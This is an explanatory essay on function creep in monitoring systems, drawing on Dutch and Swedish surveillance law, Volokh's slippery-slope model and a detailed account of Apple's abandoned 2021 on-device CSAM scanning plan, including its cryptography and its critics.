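# Function creep in safety monitoring: from phone scanning for child abuse images to controls on AI computing power

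## What function creep is and how the argument from it runs

Function creep is a gradual change in what people use a data-processing system for, one that alters the system's character and is open to dispute. The term comes up in debates over monitoring by governments and companies, including police databases, border cameras, workplace badges and the scanning of private messages for images of child abuse. People who use the term are usually also arguing that a system built for a purpose almost everybody accepts will end up serving purposes many people would have refused at the start, and that this is a reason to be wary of building it. Critics now make the same argument about the monitoring of artificial intelligence (AI).

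### The systems in question

A service can find known child sexual abuse material (CSAM) by looking for copies of images that investigators have already identified. Its software turns each picture into a perceptual hash, a short fingerprint that stays nearly the same when someone resizes or recompresses the image, and compares it with a hash list, a database of fingerprints of known material. This method misses pictures that nobody has catalogued, so to find those the service needs a classifier, a model that predicts whether new content belongs to a category.

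Both methods need access to the content. End-to-end encryption denies the provider that access, because only the sender's and receiver's devices can decrypt the content. Client-side scanning avoids this problem by checking content on the user's own device, before encryption or after decryption. Apple announced such a system in 2021 but never deployed it. European lawmakers have argued over two legal arrangements for scanning. Under voluntary scanning, a provider chooses to scan and has legal permission to do so. Under a detection order, an authority requires a service to search for specified material.

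In AI, usage monitoring means an AI company's automated and human review of what people ask its models to do. Compute governance applies rules and technical measures to the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI. Some of those measures are on-chip mechanisms, which are hardware, firmware or software, in or attached to an AI chip, that report on or limit its use. Location verification, for example, checks where an exported chip is, perhaps by timing its reply to a signal. A chip that reveals its location is engineered very differently from a phone that checks photographs, but in all of these systems a machine observes, a rule defines what counts as a finding, and somebody receives the result. People can change any of those parts after the system is running.

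### What the term means

The law scholar Koops (2021) defines function creep as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in the proper activity of a system that processes data. Hundreds of publications use the phrase every year, but Koops found that nobody had written a paper about the concept itself before his own, *The concept of function creep*.

A system's "proper activity" is what it ought to do, which is much narrower than what it can do. A camera near a border may exist to pick out vehicles for immigration checks, though it could record anybody's journeys. A "transformative" change is a change in kind. Adding one fingerprint of a political leaflet to a hash list of abuse images makes it a different kind of list, whereas adding a thousand more fingerprints of abuse images only makes it longer. Koops adds that such changes look linear but are not, because each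 step resembles the one before while together they produce something new.

"Imperceptibly" is the word most likely to mislead, since it suggests secrecy. In a longer summary of the paper, Koops explains that function creep differs from innovation because people have not sufficiently acknowledged that the change transforms the system and therefore needs discussion. A parliament can openly vote for an expansion and still treat it as a small adjustment. The change is "therewith" contestable because the discussion it needed never took place, and a critic can fairly ask for it now.

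A claim of function creep can be contestable and still be right. Koops also asks why writers chose the unflattering word "creep", which suggests stealth and the uncanny, and answers that it is useful in debate. People who call something function creep are asserting that small steps have added up to a change in kind, and demanding an argument about it. The label alone is therefore poor evidence that anyone has been harmed.

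Other writers use the term more loosely. *It all happened so slowly* (Dahl and Sætnan, 2009), a study of forensic DNA databases, uses it for changes in the use of a technology, especially additions to it. *Criminal Data Function Creep* (Lageson, 2026) applies it to the unintended use of data for another purpose. Neither definition depends on whether anybody acknowledged or debated the change, so both will cover more cases than Koops's.

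Kornweitz makes a more basic objection in *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, an essay for the AI Now Institute. Koops describes a system as having a proper activity from which it strays. Kornweitz replies that engineers build face recognition and other algorithmic systems in order to repurpose them, so creep is how they normally work, and that whoever has the power to declare a system's purpose also decides what counts as straying. This objection is stronger for a face-recognition model, which has no single purpose to depart from, than for a hash list that a statute confines to images of child abuse, since anybody can compare the list with the statute. If Kornweitz is right that repurposing is routine, the argument against building such systems also becomes stronger, because there is more reason to expect expansion.

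### Mission creep, innovation, dual use and abuse

Function creep is the spread of a system to new uses, whereas mission creep is the growth of an organisation's task. The two can be hard to separate, as a Dutch case shows. The Royal Netherlands Marechaussee, the force responsible for migration control, makes spot checks on motorways near the Belgian and German borders to combat irregular migration, human smuggling and identity fraud. In August 2012 it introduced Amigo-boras, a smart-camera system that picks out vehicles by automatic risk profiling. Since 28 January 2016 it has also been able to use the cameras for crime control. Dekkers (2019), in *Mobility, control and technology in border areas*, heard calls from politicians and from officers on the road to widen the goals of the checks themselves, but legislation had not moved in that direction. The cameras therefore gained a new function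 while the legal mission of the checks stayed the same. Someone who considers fighting crime part of any police force's job would see a smaller change, and could point out that officers were already free to act on offences they came across during a check.

Ordinary innovation also gives systems new uses. Kornweitz mentions systems that control workers' access to company grounds, which a company may repurpose to track attendance or to detect whether workers wear face masks and keep their distance during the Covid-19 pandemic. By Koops's test, mask detection is innovation if the employer announces it as a new function, gives reasons and lets staff object, but function creep if it arrives as a routine update to the door software. It is slightly awkward that two identical systems can be classified differently, but this follows from a definition that depends on how people treated the change.

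A dual-use technology suits both civilian and military purposes from the day it exists. A case on the boundary between dual use and function creep involves the World Food Programme (WFP), the United Nations agency that distributes food aid. Its local partners in conflict areas enter the biometric data of aid recipients into a database called SCOPE. When the WFP announced that Palantir, an American data-analytics firm with ties to the intelligence sector, would help to streamline its logistics, Red Crescent workers in Syria feared retribution from the Assad government, because the deal suggested that they might be supplying data to American agencies. According to the WFP, Palantir had no access to the SCOPE data. Kornweitz counts this as function creep in which no function changed but a merely possible use put people in danger. It cannot be function creep on Koops's definition, because the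 database kept doing exactly what it had done before. The workers feared a dual-use potential that the partnership had made visible.

Plain abuse breaks a system's rules without changing them. Dutch border officers can stop a vehicle without reasonable suspicion if they are looking for migration offences, but they may not start a check on a hunch about drugs. An officer who invents a migration motive to stop a suspected dealer abuses the power. If a whole unit does this every week and its superiors count the drug seizures as a success, drug control at some point becomes the purpose of the checks. The abuse has then turned into function creep, even though nobody has amended the law.

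### Three routes by which monitoring widens

Markus Naarttijärvi, whose doctoral thesis followed Swedish surveillance law from 1945 to 2013, describes the routes function creep takes in Verfassungsblog's *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (2022). The familiar route is adding new functions. In the early 1970s Sweden allowed preventive surveillance, including phone tapping under a court order, of suspected members of foreign terrorist organisations whom it wanted to deport but could not because they would be in danger on return. In a normal year this meant three people at most. Legislators described the law as a serious departure from normal safeguards, tolerable only because it affected so few people. After the murder of prime minister Olof Palme in 1986, a committee considered extending the powers to Swedish citizens and decided against it, as did a second inquiry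 soon afterwards. Then in 2007, after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the bombings in Madrid and London, a new act gave the Swedish Security Service a wider preventive mandate. The government defended the act by citing the old deportation rules as proof that it was not unprecedented.

A system can also change in character while its legal mandate stays the same, because the technology it uses improves. Naarttijärvi calls such changes altered affordances, where an affordance is something a technology lets its users do. In the 1960s, communications metadata, the record of who contacted whom, meant a list of numbers dialled from a landline. Today it can include a phone's minute-by-minute location. Swedish legislators kept reusing the same assessment of its effect on privacy, almost word for word, until the Court of Justice of the European Union forced them to change course.

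The last route is the removal of safeguards. The 2007 act let the Security Service act only where there were "particular reasons to assume" that a specific person would commit certain serious crimes. An evaluation found this test hard to meet in practice, because evidence strong enough to meet it tended to justify a full criminal investigation anyway. In 2015 legislators replaced it with a "significant risk" test and set an even lower threshold for people linked to a dangerous organisation. Safeguards on signals intelligence were also loosened. A 2008 law let the defence radio establishment collect from cables that cross the Swedish border, and after a public outcry the government kept the police from directing that collection. In 2013 the Security Service and the national police gained the power to direct it, on condition that they received nothing about matters under criminal investigation.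 In 2019 a rule against using the material in criminal investigations replaced that condition.

Naarttijärvi distinguishes such rollbacks from function creep because the purpose of the surveillance stays largely the same. His conclusion therefore sorts the history into depth, width and safeguards, with changes in technology affecting all three. The distinction matters less to somebody under surveillance, because a power that once required evidence of a future crime and now requires only a risk is a different power, even if its name stays the same. Naarttijärvi warns that the public is less likely to notice these legal technicalities than a new mandate.

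### Seven dimensions of expansion

Sweden's changes did not all run in one direction, and the usual image of a single slope hides that. A monitoring system can widen along seven dimensions:

| Dimension | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | What the system looks for | Dutch border cameras take on crime as well as migration offences |
| People covered | Whose data it examines | Swedish preventive tapping reaches beyond foreigners under deportation orders |
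| Threshold for a flag | How much suspicion or similarity counts as a finding | "Particular reasons to assume" becomes "significant risk" |
| Recipients | Who learns of the finding | Swedish police go on receiving intelligence reports after a criminal investigation opens |
| Consequences | What happens to a person afterwards | A match that used to block an upload now starts a police inquiry |
| Retention | How long the records last | Street cameras that overwrote their tapes daily now keep them |
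| Voluntary to compulsory | Whether the operator may decline | A service that scanned by choice receives a detection order |

The examples for consequences, retention and compulsion are invented; the others come from the Dutch and Swedish histories. A promise that a scanner will only ever look for CSAM covers only the first of the table's seven rows. Even if the scanner looked only for CSAM, it could later examine everybody's messages, flag on weaker evidence and report straight to the police.

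Movement along a dimension is not always function creep in Koops's sense. Keeping records for 31 days instead of 30, for example, does not transform the system. Movement can also go towards tighter limits. When Sweden gave its police access to stored metadata in 2012, law enforcement agencies authorised their own requests. Since 2019, following a judgment of the EU court, prosecutors have authorised them instead.

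### The argument in five premises

As a reason against building a system, the argument from function creep needs five premises:

1. People can point the system at other targets, or widen it along another dimension.
2. Someone with power will want to.
3. The restraints on them will fail.
4. Without the system the expansion would not have happened, or would have cost more.
5. The harm of the expansion outweighs the benefit of the system.

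Dekkers gathers a different set of five conditions for function creep from earlier writers. Three come from Mordini and Massari: the lack of a clear policy on how to use the technology, unmet demand for some function, and a small first addition that sets a precedent. Dahl and Sætnan supply the other two, a technology that can do more than its present job and a political change that sets the process off. These conditions concern ability, demand or restraint, but not whether the expansion would have happened anyway or whether it does more harm than the system does good. A person can therefore expect function creep and still favour building the system, if some other tool would have done the same harm just as easily or if the original purpose is important enough.

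An example with invented numbers shows how the premises combine. Suppose there is a 0.9 chance that people can widen the system, a 0.8 chance that someone powerful then wants to, and a 0.5 chance that the restraints then fail. The probability of expansion is 0.36. If half of those expansions would have happened without the system, the probability of an expansion caused by the system is 0.18. If an expansion does 100 units of harm, the system's expected harm is 18, which outweighs 10 units of good. But if the restraints fail one time in ten, the expected harm drops to 3.6 and the system is worth having. The argument therefore doesn't require certainty at any step, but it does require a rough estimate of how often restraints fail.

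### How one system makes the next use cheaper

The premise that expansion would otherwise have been harder has the best-developed theory behind it. Volokh (2003), in the law review article *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, counts as a slippery slope any case in which decision A, which a person may like, makes others materially more likely to make decision B, which that person opposes. A and B need not be logically linked. He argues that being able to draw a clear line between them is no comfort, because other people will decide where the line goes.

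Volokh's cost-lowering slope doesn't require anyone to change their mind about right and wrong. Let F be the cost of building a monitoring system and m the cost of adding one use to it, with F = 100 and m = 2 as illustrative figures that are not Volokh's own. A use of value B justifies building the system only if B > F + m, but once the system exists, for whatever reason, the use is worth adding if B > m. A use worth 10 therefore doesn't justify building the system, since 10 is less than 102, but is worth adding to an existing one, since 10 is more than 2. The same is true of every use worth between 2 and 102.

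In real systems, converting to another use may have its own cost, c. The test then becomes B > m + c, and fewer uses become newly worthwhile. With c = 50, the range is 52 to 102, so the use worth 10 fails again. Volokh gives the example of a government that creates such a cost by deliberately buying cameras incompatible with face-recognition software. The argument is weaker when many small uses can together justify building the system. Thirteen uses worth 10 each bring 130 against a cost of 126, so a government that wanted all thirteen might have built the system anyway. The respectable first purpose would then have given it an occasion to build, and perhaps an excuse.

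Volokh imagines a proposal to put video cameras on street lamps, with the tapes recycled daily and no face recognition. One fifth of voters oppose any cameras, another fifth like this modest version but oppose anything more, and the remaining 60% would welcome archives and face recognition. In each of the two groups that like cameras, 30% think them too expensive and vote no. The modest plan passes with 56% of the vote, 14 points from the moderates and 42 from the enthusiasts. The full version would have got only the 42 at the outset. A few years later, the cameras are already up, so the objection about expense has gone and the full version passes with 60%. The moderates who voted for the modest plan have helped to bring about the outcome they liked least.

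The slope depends on voters whose preference looks odd but is ordinary, 18% of the public in this example. They would rather have no cameras because of the cost, but once the money is spent they want the most for it. If nobody thinks that way, the middle position holds. Volokh gives a case in which 30% want no cameras, 40% want the modest version and 30% want everything. The moderates join the enthusiasts to install the cameras, then join the opponents to block anything further.

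A first system can make later measures easier in ways other than saving money. Volokh advises decision-makers to ask what information, tools, experience and legal power a measure would give the government, and what each would make easier. His example of legal power is gun registration. Searching every home for banned guns would violate the American constitution, but an entry in a register might provide probable cause for a warrant to search that owner's house. He notes that confiscation followed registration in England, New York City and Australia, but says we cannot be sure that registration helped cause it.

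### When the barrier is law or politics

The obvious objection is that cost is often not what stops governments. Many kinds of surveillance are already cheap, but a statute, a court or the fear of losing an election prevents them. If L stands for these legal and political obstacles, the test for an added use becomes B > m + L. When L is 100, the use worth 10 fails after the system exists just as it failed before. On this view, the strength of the law is what matters, and refusing to build a useful system achieves little.

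The reply is right about the small, tempting uses but less reassuring about the large ones. With L at 100, the band of uses that the system makes worthwhile moves up to those worth between 102 and 202, which are the uses that someone powerful wants badly, typically after a shock. L can also change once the system exists. Sweden's history illustrates both points. The state already knew how to tap a telephone in 1973, so for more than three decades the barrier to preventive tapping of the wider public was one of principle. That barrier withstood the murder of a prime minister but fell after years of terrorist attacks abroad, when the government used the narrow old law to argue that the broad new one was nothing special. The old law had lowered the legal barrier to the new one, but Sweden might well have made the change without that precedent, since Naarttijärvi observes that most Western states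 moved the same way in those years.

If law is the barrier to function creep, strong law also makes some systems easier to accept. Volokh describes a "slippery slope inefficiency", in which a measure that most people think good on its own fails because enough of them fear what it will lead to. A constitutional right that blocks the feared second step lets those people vote for the first. The legal rule closest to this problem is purpose limitation, which forbids using data collected for one stated purpose in ways incompatible with that purpose. How reassuring such a rule is depends on how hard it is to amend and whether anyone outside the operating agency can detect violations.

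De Vries (2011) gives a more pessimistic answer, drawn from policy theory. *Hoe waarschijnlijk is function creep* ("How likely is function creep") argues that the creep is structural, because policy makers are always looking for new instruments to reach their goals and an existing one is readily available. In his view, democratic control, checks and procedures can curb the abuse to some degree but can almost never prevent the creep itself. He infers this from several models of how policy develops, which gives a reason to expect pressure on every system but does not measure how often that pressure leads to new uses.

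### What evidence would settle each premise

The claim that people can redirect a system is technical, and a demonstration can settle it. If researchers make a CSAM scanner flag something else without rebuilding it, the claim holds for that design, even if nobody has ever deployed it. The claim that someone powerful will want to redirect the system needs documents, such as bills, ministerial requests, court orders or records of police lobbying. Proposals that never came into force, such as Apple's plan and the European proposals for mandatory scanning, can supply both kinds of evidence, but they can't show a restraint failing in use.

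Estimating how often limits fail requires studying systems that ran for years under stated limits, and recording the limits that held along with those that broke. To judge whether the system made a difference, one has to compare it with a country or period that faced the same pressures without it. If the same expansion happened there at about the same time and cost, the system probably did little to cause it. The balance of harm and benefit is the hardest to establish. It requires figures for what the system achieves at its original task, the people it wrongly flags, and the people the expansion exposes, and the agencies that hold these figures often have an interest in what they show.

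Most writing on function creep lists cases. Such a list can prove that creep happens, and a good one shows how, but it cannot show how often without a count of all comparable systems. Suppose a researcher finds 20 systems that crept. The rate is 80% if there are 25 comparable systems in total, and 1% if there are 2,000. The cases are also not a random sample, because nobody has a reason to write an article about a database that has been used only for its stated purpose for thirty years. Dekkers studied the Dutch cameras in depth because their use had just expanded, which is a sensible way to learn how expansion works but does not show how common it is.

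A count of known cases could also understate the rate of function creep, because many cases will go unrecorded if creep is as hard to perceive as Koops's definition implies. The result also depends on the date of the count. A researcher surveying Swedish surveillance law would have counted the limits on preventive tapping as a success in 2000 but as a failure in 2010. Two researchers will also reach different totals if one counts every added use, as Dahl and Sætnan's wording allows, and the other counts only changes in kind that went unacknowledged.

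Volokh saw part of the problem in 2003 and suggested case studies of situations where a slippery slope seemed plausible but no slippage occurred. A proper estimate would go further, starting from a register of all the monitoring systems of one type that began in a given period, drawn up before anyone knew how they turned out. It would then follow each system for the same number of years and record every move along the seven dimensions, including inward moves.

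## Apple's 2021 plan to scan photos on the phone

On 5 August 2021 Apple announced that its phones and tablets would check users' photos for known CSAM before uploading them to iCloud, its online storage service. It published the cryptography, error rates and safeguards in unusual detail. Apple paused the plan within a month and dropped it in December 2022. It never switched the scanner on, so the episode can provide evidence of capability and demand, but not of repurposing.

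Apple's technical summary, *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021), described three features that would start in the United States: warnings in the Messages app when a child receives or is about to send a sexually explicit picture, new responses from Siri and Search to queries about child abuse, and detection of known CSAM in iCloud Photos. The Messages feature used a classifier on the child's device and sent alerts only to parents who had requested them for children under 13. Only the iCloud feature could lead to a user being reported to an outside body. The summary also said, "Our efforts will evolve and expand over time," which was bound to worry anyone thinking about function creep.

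Other companies already scanned photos on their own servers for CSAM. Apple could have done the same, since it did not yet offer end-to-end encryption for iCloud photos. It chose to make the comparison on the phone so that it would learn nothing about pictures not on the list.

### How the phone would have checked a photo

American law allows only one non-governmental organisation, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), to possess CSAM, so Apple could not make the hash list itself. NCMEC and similar organisations would hash the images they had catalogued and pass the hashes to Apple, which would encrypt the list and include it in the operating system on every device.

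In Apple's design, if a user had iCloud Photos switched on, the phone would run NeuralHash, Apple's perceptual hash, on each picture before uploading it. NeuralHash reduces a picture to a string of bits that should stay the same even if the picture is cropped or converted to black and white.

The phone then has to compare the string with the list. Apple did not want users to be able to read the list, because offenders could misuse it, and it did not want to learn the hashes of innocent photos. Private set intersection meets both requirements by letting two parties find what their lists have in common without showing each other the rest.

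Bhowmick, Boneh and colleagues (2021), in *The Apple PSI System*, set out the mathematics. A public function H turns each hash into a point on an elliptic curve. Anyone can add such points together or multiply them by whole numbers, but nobody knows a practical way to work back from the product to the multiplier. Apple picks a secret number α and publishes L = αG, where G is a standard point on the curve. For each listed image with hash x, it stores the blinded value P = αH(x) in a table. When the user's photo has hash y, the phone looks up the value P in a cell where an entry for y would sit, picks random numbers β and γ, and computes:

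Q = βH(y) + γG

S = βP + γL

The phone sends Q to Apple and derives an encryption key from S. If the photo is on the list, x equals y, so S = βαH(y) + γαG = αQ. Apple knows α, so it can compute S from Q and derive the same key. If the photo is not on the list, Apple cannot compute S from Q and so cannot derive the key. The phone goes through the same steps in both cases and does not know α, so neither the phone nor its owner can tell whether there was a match.

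The phone sends the result to iCloud with the photo, in what Apple called a safety voucher. The voucher contains the photo's hash and a "visual derivative", such as a low-resolution copy. *A Review of the Cryptography Behind the Apple PSI System* (Pinkas, 2021), a cryptographer's assessment that Apple published, describes two layers of encryption around them. Apple can open the outer layer only if the photo is on the list. Opening it does not yet reveal the picture, because the phone has locked the inner layer with a second key that it uses for all of that user's vouchers. Each outer layer Apple opens gives it one share of that key.

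This is threshold secret sharing. In the simplest version, the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each share is one point on the line. Recovering the secret takes two shares, because lines through a single point can cross the axis at any height. Curves of higher degree need more points, so a designer can choose how many shares are required. Apple gave the example of a secret split into a thousand shares, where any ten are enough to rebuild it and nine reveal nothing.

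Apple could have learned something about a user from even a small number of matches, so the phone would have replaced some real vouchers at random with synthetic ones that initially looked like matches. Apple said it could not count an account's matches below the threshold. But under Bhowmick and colleagues' definition, the server receives the identifiers of real and synthetic matches mixed together, so Apple would have had an approximate count.

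Periodically, perhaps once a week, Apple's server tests whether an account has passed the threshold. If it has, the server rebuilds the inner key and opens only the visual derivatives of the matching photos. A second perceptual hash, which runs only on the server, then removes pictures that someone has altered to fool NeuralHash. A human reviewer looks at the rest. If the images show abuse, the reviewer disables the account and reports the user to NCMEC, which works with the police. Users who believe Apple has made a mistake can appeal.

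### Why the threshold was 30

Apple tested NeuralHash on 100 million photos that were not CSAM and found 3 false matches with NCMEC's list. A test on about 500,000 images of adult pornography found none. In its security review, Apple (2021) assumed a higher error rate of one in a million and a photo library larger than any it stored. On those assumptions, it chose an initial threshold of 30 matches to keep the chance of wrongly flagging any given account below one in a trillion. Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children Frequently Asked Questions* (2021) gives the same target as a yearly chance. Apple called the safety margin two orders of magnitude, but one in a million is only about 33 times the rate it measured.

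The margin was still generous. If false matches occur independently, an account needs roughly six million photos before its chance of passing 30 false matches reaches one in a trillion. Independence is the weaker assumption, because forty nearly identical shots of one scene have much the same hash, and if one falsely matches, the others probably will too. The second hash and the human reviewer were meant to catch such cases.

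This arithmetic doesn't cover deliberate attacks. *More on Apple's Client-side CSAM Scanning*, a post on the security blog Educated Guesswork, pointed out that somebody who knew the hash of a listed image could make an innocuous picture with the same hash. The attacker would need to know the NeuralHash algorithm, which Apple had not disclosed, but could perhaps extract it from the phone's software. Apple was relying on outside researchers to do the same thing to check its promises, so it could hardly argue that this was impossible.

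### What kept the scanner to its purpose

A one-in-a-trillion error rate measures accidents. It has no bearing on whether somebody might put other pictures on the list, and for that risk Apple offered a different set of protections:

| Safeguard | What enforced it | What could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Vouchers reveal nothing about photos off the list, and no pictures below the threshold | Cryptography | A different list or threshold in a software update |
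| The phone checks only photos bound for iCloud | Company policy, written into the software | A software update |
| Every user in the world has the same list | Company policy, which outsiders could partly check | Filtering by country on Apple's servers |
| Child-safety bodies in at least two jurisdictions must supply each entry | Company policy, which an auditor could check | Two governments acting together, or Apple dropping the rule |
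| A person confirms that the pictures show abuse before any report | Company policy | New instructions to reviewers |
| Apple refuses government requests to add other material | Company policy | A legal order that Apple could not resist, or a change of mind |

No law enforced these safeguards. In its documents, Apple mentions the crime of possessing CSAM and its own duty to report any it learns of, but cites no statute that would have confined the list to images of abuse. The law even prevented one check, because Apple could not lawfully hold the images behind the hashes and so could not look at them. In its security review, Apple assumed that other pictures might get onto the list through error or coercion.

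The cryptography was strong, but the protection it gave users depended on the list of image hashes Apple had loaded. Bhowmick and colleagues require that a malicious server learn nothing about a user's photos beyond the result of comparing them with the list, and their proofs hold for any set of hashes. If the list included a photograph of a protest, the protocol would report matches with it just as reliably, and the blinding that hides the list from offenders would also stop a protester from finding the entry.

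Apple's main answer was to use only hashes that appeared in the collections of at least two child-safety organisations not controlled by the same government. This rule was missing from its first technical summary but set out in its security review. A government would then need help from abroad to add a political image. To illustrate with invented numbers, if each organisation had a one in ten chance of accepting a particular bad entry, and the two acted independently, the chance that both would accept it would be one in a hundred. The rule would also have excluded genuine abuse images that only one country's organisations had catalogued.

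The weak assumption is again that the databases are independent. The blogger at Educated Guesswork objected that two governments could agree to add each other's images to their databases, either once or under a standing arrangement like Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries. The blogger also asked which foreign organisation would provide the second collection, since only NCMEC's role was clear.

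Apple planned to use one list worldwide, which was meant to stop it from targeting individuals or countries. It would publish a root hash, a short code that changes if anything in the list changes, and users could compare this with the code on their own phones. An auditor could confirm, in a secure room on Apple's campus, that the company had built the list only from entries common to the participating organisations. The blogger accepted the general reasoning but found ways around it. Apple could put every country's banned pictures on one list and sort the matches by country on its servers. Users would also have to rely on the phone they were checking to report its code correctly. Researchers could read the software, but most of it was not open source, and Apple had a record of being unenthusiastic about people who studied it. The blogger was also a little surprised that Apple had not offered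 a zero-knowledge proof, which anybody could verify without seeing the list.

Apple chose to restrict the scanner to iCloud photos. Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, called it a "profound misunderstanding" to think the phone would look at anything else. The blogger replied that Federighi should have judged the scanner by how easily Apple could extend it. A voucher already carries a small copy of the picture, so reviewers would not need the original in iCloud, and checking every photo on the phone would be fairly easy. Apple could even have reached pictures inside other companies' apps, since many of them use Apple's software to display images.

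Human review made repurposing harder than critics usually acknowledged. If someone added protest photographs to the list and thirty matches turned up in one account, a reviewer would see pictures of a demonstration and not file a report. A government would therefore have to both corrupt the list and compel Apple to change its reviewers' instructions. The threshold of about thirty matches also made the scanner a poor tool for finding people who hold a single banned leaflet. But Apple controlled both the reviewers and the threshold, so a government that could force one change could probably force the others.

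### The objections of August 2021 and Apple's replies

On 19 August, in a letter hosted by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2021), about ninety organisations, including Privacy International and the Tor Project, asked Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, to abandon the plan. They predicted that governments would press Apple and its competitors, perhaps by law, to search for images of human rights abuses or political protests, content that companies had labelled terrorist, and unflattering pictures of politicians. They also expected pressure to extend the scanning from iCloud uploads to everything on the device. In terms of the seven dimensions of expansion, they predicted new targets, wider coverage and a move from voluntary to compulsory scanning.

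Some objections to the Messages feature, which used no hash list and sent nothing to Apple, were unrelated to function creep. The letter warned that algorithms for recognising sexually explicit pictures often flag art and health information by mistake, and that alerting a parent could endanger a child in an abusive home. New America's *A Technical Explainer on Apple’s Concerning Privacy Changes* raised the particular danger to LGBTQ+ teenagers, whose messages might trigger the warnings more often.

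Apple first defended its plan by promising to refuse government demands to scan for other images. 9to5Mac (2021) reported the worry that a repressive state might supply hashes of the photograph of a man facing tanks near Tiananmen Square, which China censors, and quoted Apple as saying, "Apple will refuse any such demands." In version 1.1 of its list of questions and answers, Apple answered the same concern with "No" and added that the system's design would prevent such use. Apple also said it had refused earlier government demands to weaken users' privacy.

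In MacRumors' *Craig Federighi Acknowledges Confusion Around Apple Child Safety Features* (2021), Federighi also argued that researchers constantly inspect the phone's software, so they would notice if Apple widened the scanner's scope. This is an advantage over scanning on a company's servers, which outsiders cannot inspect. Inspection could reveal an expansion after it happened but not prevent one, and it would not cover changes to the part of the process that ran on Apple's servers.

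The disagreement was over whether a company that has built a scanner can still refuse to widen its use. Before building one, Apple can tell a government that the system doesn't exist and would be expensive and dangerous to create. Once the scanner exists, the government needs only a new entry on a list, and Apple can refuse only on principle. This is Volokh's cost-lowering slope, with Apple paying to build the scanner. Apple's past refusals are therefore weaker evidence than they seem that it would refuse to widen the scanning, because they concerned systems it would have had to build or degrade.

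Some of the dangers that critics saw in the plan already existed. In 2021 Apple could read photos in iCloud, and a government could have demanded that it search them for political images on its servers, with no new code on any phone. The plan therefore added only a modest risk for those photos. The new capability was comparison software on the phone itself. The phone also held pictures that never left it and messages that Apple could not read. Researchers have since tested on similar systems how little work it takes to give such software a second target.

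### The pause and the withdrawal

WeProtect Global Alliance's *Apple’s fresh approach to child protection can be a game-changer* welcomed the plan, noting that the alliance's own expert roundtable had made device-level measures a key recommendation. In response to critics, Apple offered to appoint an independent auditor, but the outcry continued. On 3 September, according to Fortune (2021), the company said it would "take additional time over the coming months to collect input and make improvements".

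Apple never made the improvements. In December 2022 it announced Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that puts end-to-end encryption on iCloud backups and photos, and told journalists that it had dropped the CSAM tool. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that had delivered a petition against the plan with more than 60,000 signatures, celebrated both decisions. Apple said in its statement, "Children can be protected without companies combing through personal data." This is hard to reconcile with its claim sixteen months earlier that the scanner would reveal nothing about ordinary photos.

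The two announcements together made it harder for Apple to return to scanning later. When a user turns on Advanced Data Protection, Apple can no longer read that user's photos on its servers, so scanning on the device would be the main way left to find CSAM in them. Apple gave up that method just as its own encryption would have made it most useful to the police.

### Apple adopts its critics' argument

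On 30 August 2023 Sarah Gardner, head of a new campaign group, the Heat Initiative, emailed Cook to say that her group would soon publicly ask Apple to detect, report and remove CSAM in iCloud. Erik Neuenschwander, Apple's director of user privacy and child safety, replied the next day. He wrote that Apple had consulted widely, considered scanning "from virtually every angle", and concluded that it could not carry out the 2021 proposal without endangering users' security and privacy (Apple, 2023).

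One reason Neuenschwander gave was that scanning everybody's stored data would create new openings for thieves, at a time when data breaches had more than tripled in eight years. He also warned of "a slippery slope": once a scanner existed for one kind of material, people would be tempted to search other encrypted messaging services, and to look through video, text and audio as well as images. A design made for one government might lead others to require versions for new kinds of data. He asked how users could be sure that nobody had reconfigured a tool built for one kind of surveillance to look for political activity or to support religious persecution.

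Two years earlier Apple had answered much the same question by describing its hash list, its auditors and its promise to refuse government demands. The mathematics had not changed since then, but Apple now had less faith in its own promises, or at least was less willing to rely on them. The letter is notable testimony because few people knew the design better than its makers. But it cites no experiment, no bill and no government request to widen the scanner, so it adds an expert opinion about the risk and no new example of it. Apple also had an interest in the argument, because it was replying to a campaign that accused it of abandoning children, and it sells its products partly on privacy.

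One of the letter's reasons does not fit the 2021 design. Neuenschwander mentioned innocent people who had got into trouble for sharing ordinary pictures of their babies. EFF describes two such cases, in which faulty scans at Google led to false accusations against fathers in Texas and California. The police cleared both men, but Google still permanently deleted their accounts. When people asked in 2021 about photos of children in the bath, Apple had replied that its system looked only for copies of catalogued images, which would not have included a family's own bath photos.

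### The harm that may have gone undetected

In her email, Gardner defended the plan, calling the 2021 announcement brave and arguing that users' privacy and child safety can coexist. She wrote that the plan had promised to remove millions of abuse images and videos from iCloud. She also argued that detection protects the privacy of the people in the pictures, who cannot otherwise stop strangers from sharing them. The group later raised $2 million for a national advertising campaign, according to Techdirt, which criticized the campaign.

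Gardner's figure of millions is an estimate of what Apple's system would have found. Nobody knows whether it is right, because that system, the only one that could have measured the amount of known CSAM in iCloud from Apple's side, never ran. It would also have missed some of the material that concerns campaigners, including new images, videos and any collection below the threshold. But a working scanner would have found some collections of known abuse images, and Apple finds fewer of them without it. Anyone who counts the withdrawal as a success against function creep has to weigh this loss, which is certain but of unknown size, against an expansion that might never have come.

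Two women using the names Amy and Jessica sued Apple in 2024, alleging that people had for years used iCloud to store and share images of the women's childhood abuse. They argued that Apple's failure to use available detection tools was a product defect. According to 凤凰网's *美国法院裁定苹果无需为iCloud用户上传内容担责* (2026), a Chinese news report, they hoped to represent about 2,680 victims and sought $32.8 billion and an order requiring Apple to change iCloud.

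Judge Noël Wise dismissed the case with prejudice in July 2026, so the plaintiffs cannot file the same claims again, as BNN Bloomberg's *Judge dismisses lawsuit against Apple over alleged child sexual abuse material* (2026) reported. She based the dismissal on Section 230, an American law that shields online services from liability for what their users post. She reasoned that a tool that detects CSAM has to review what users upload, so choosing whether to deploy one is a decision about moderating content, which the law protects. She did not base her ruling on whether Apple's choices had contributed to the women's injuries. The plaintiffs' lawyers said afterwards that they were considering an appeal.

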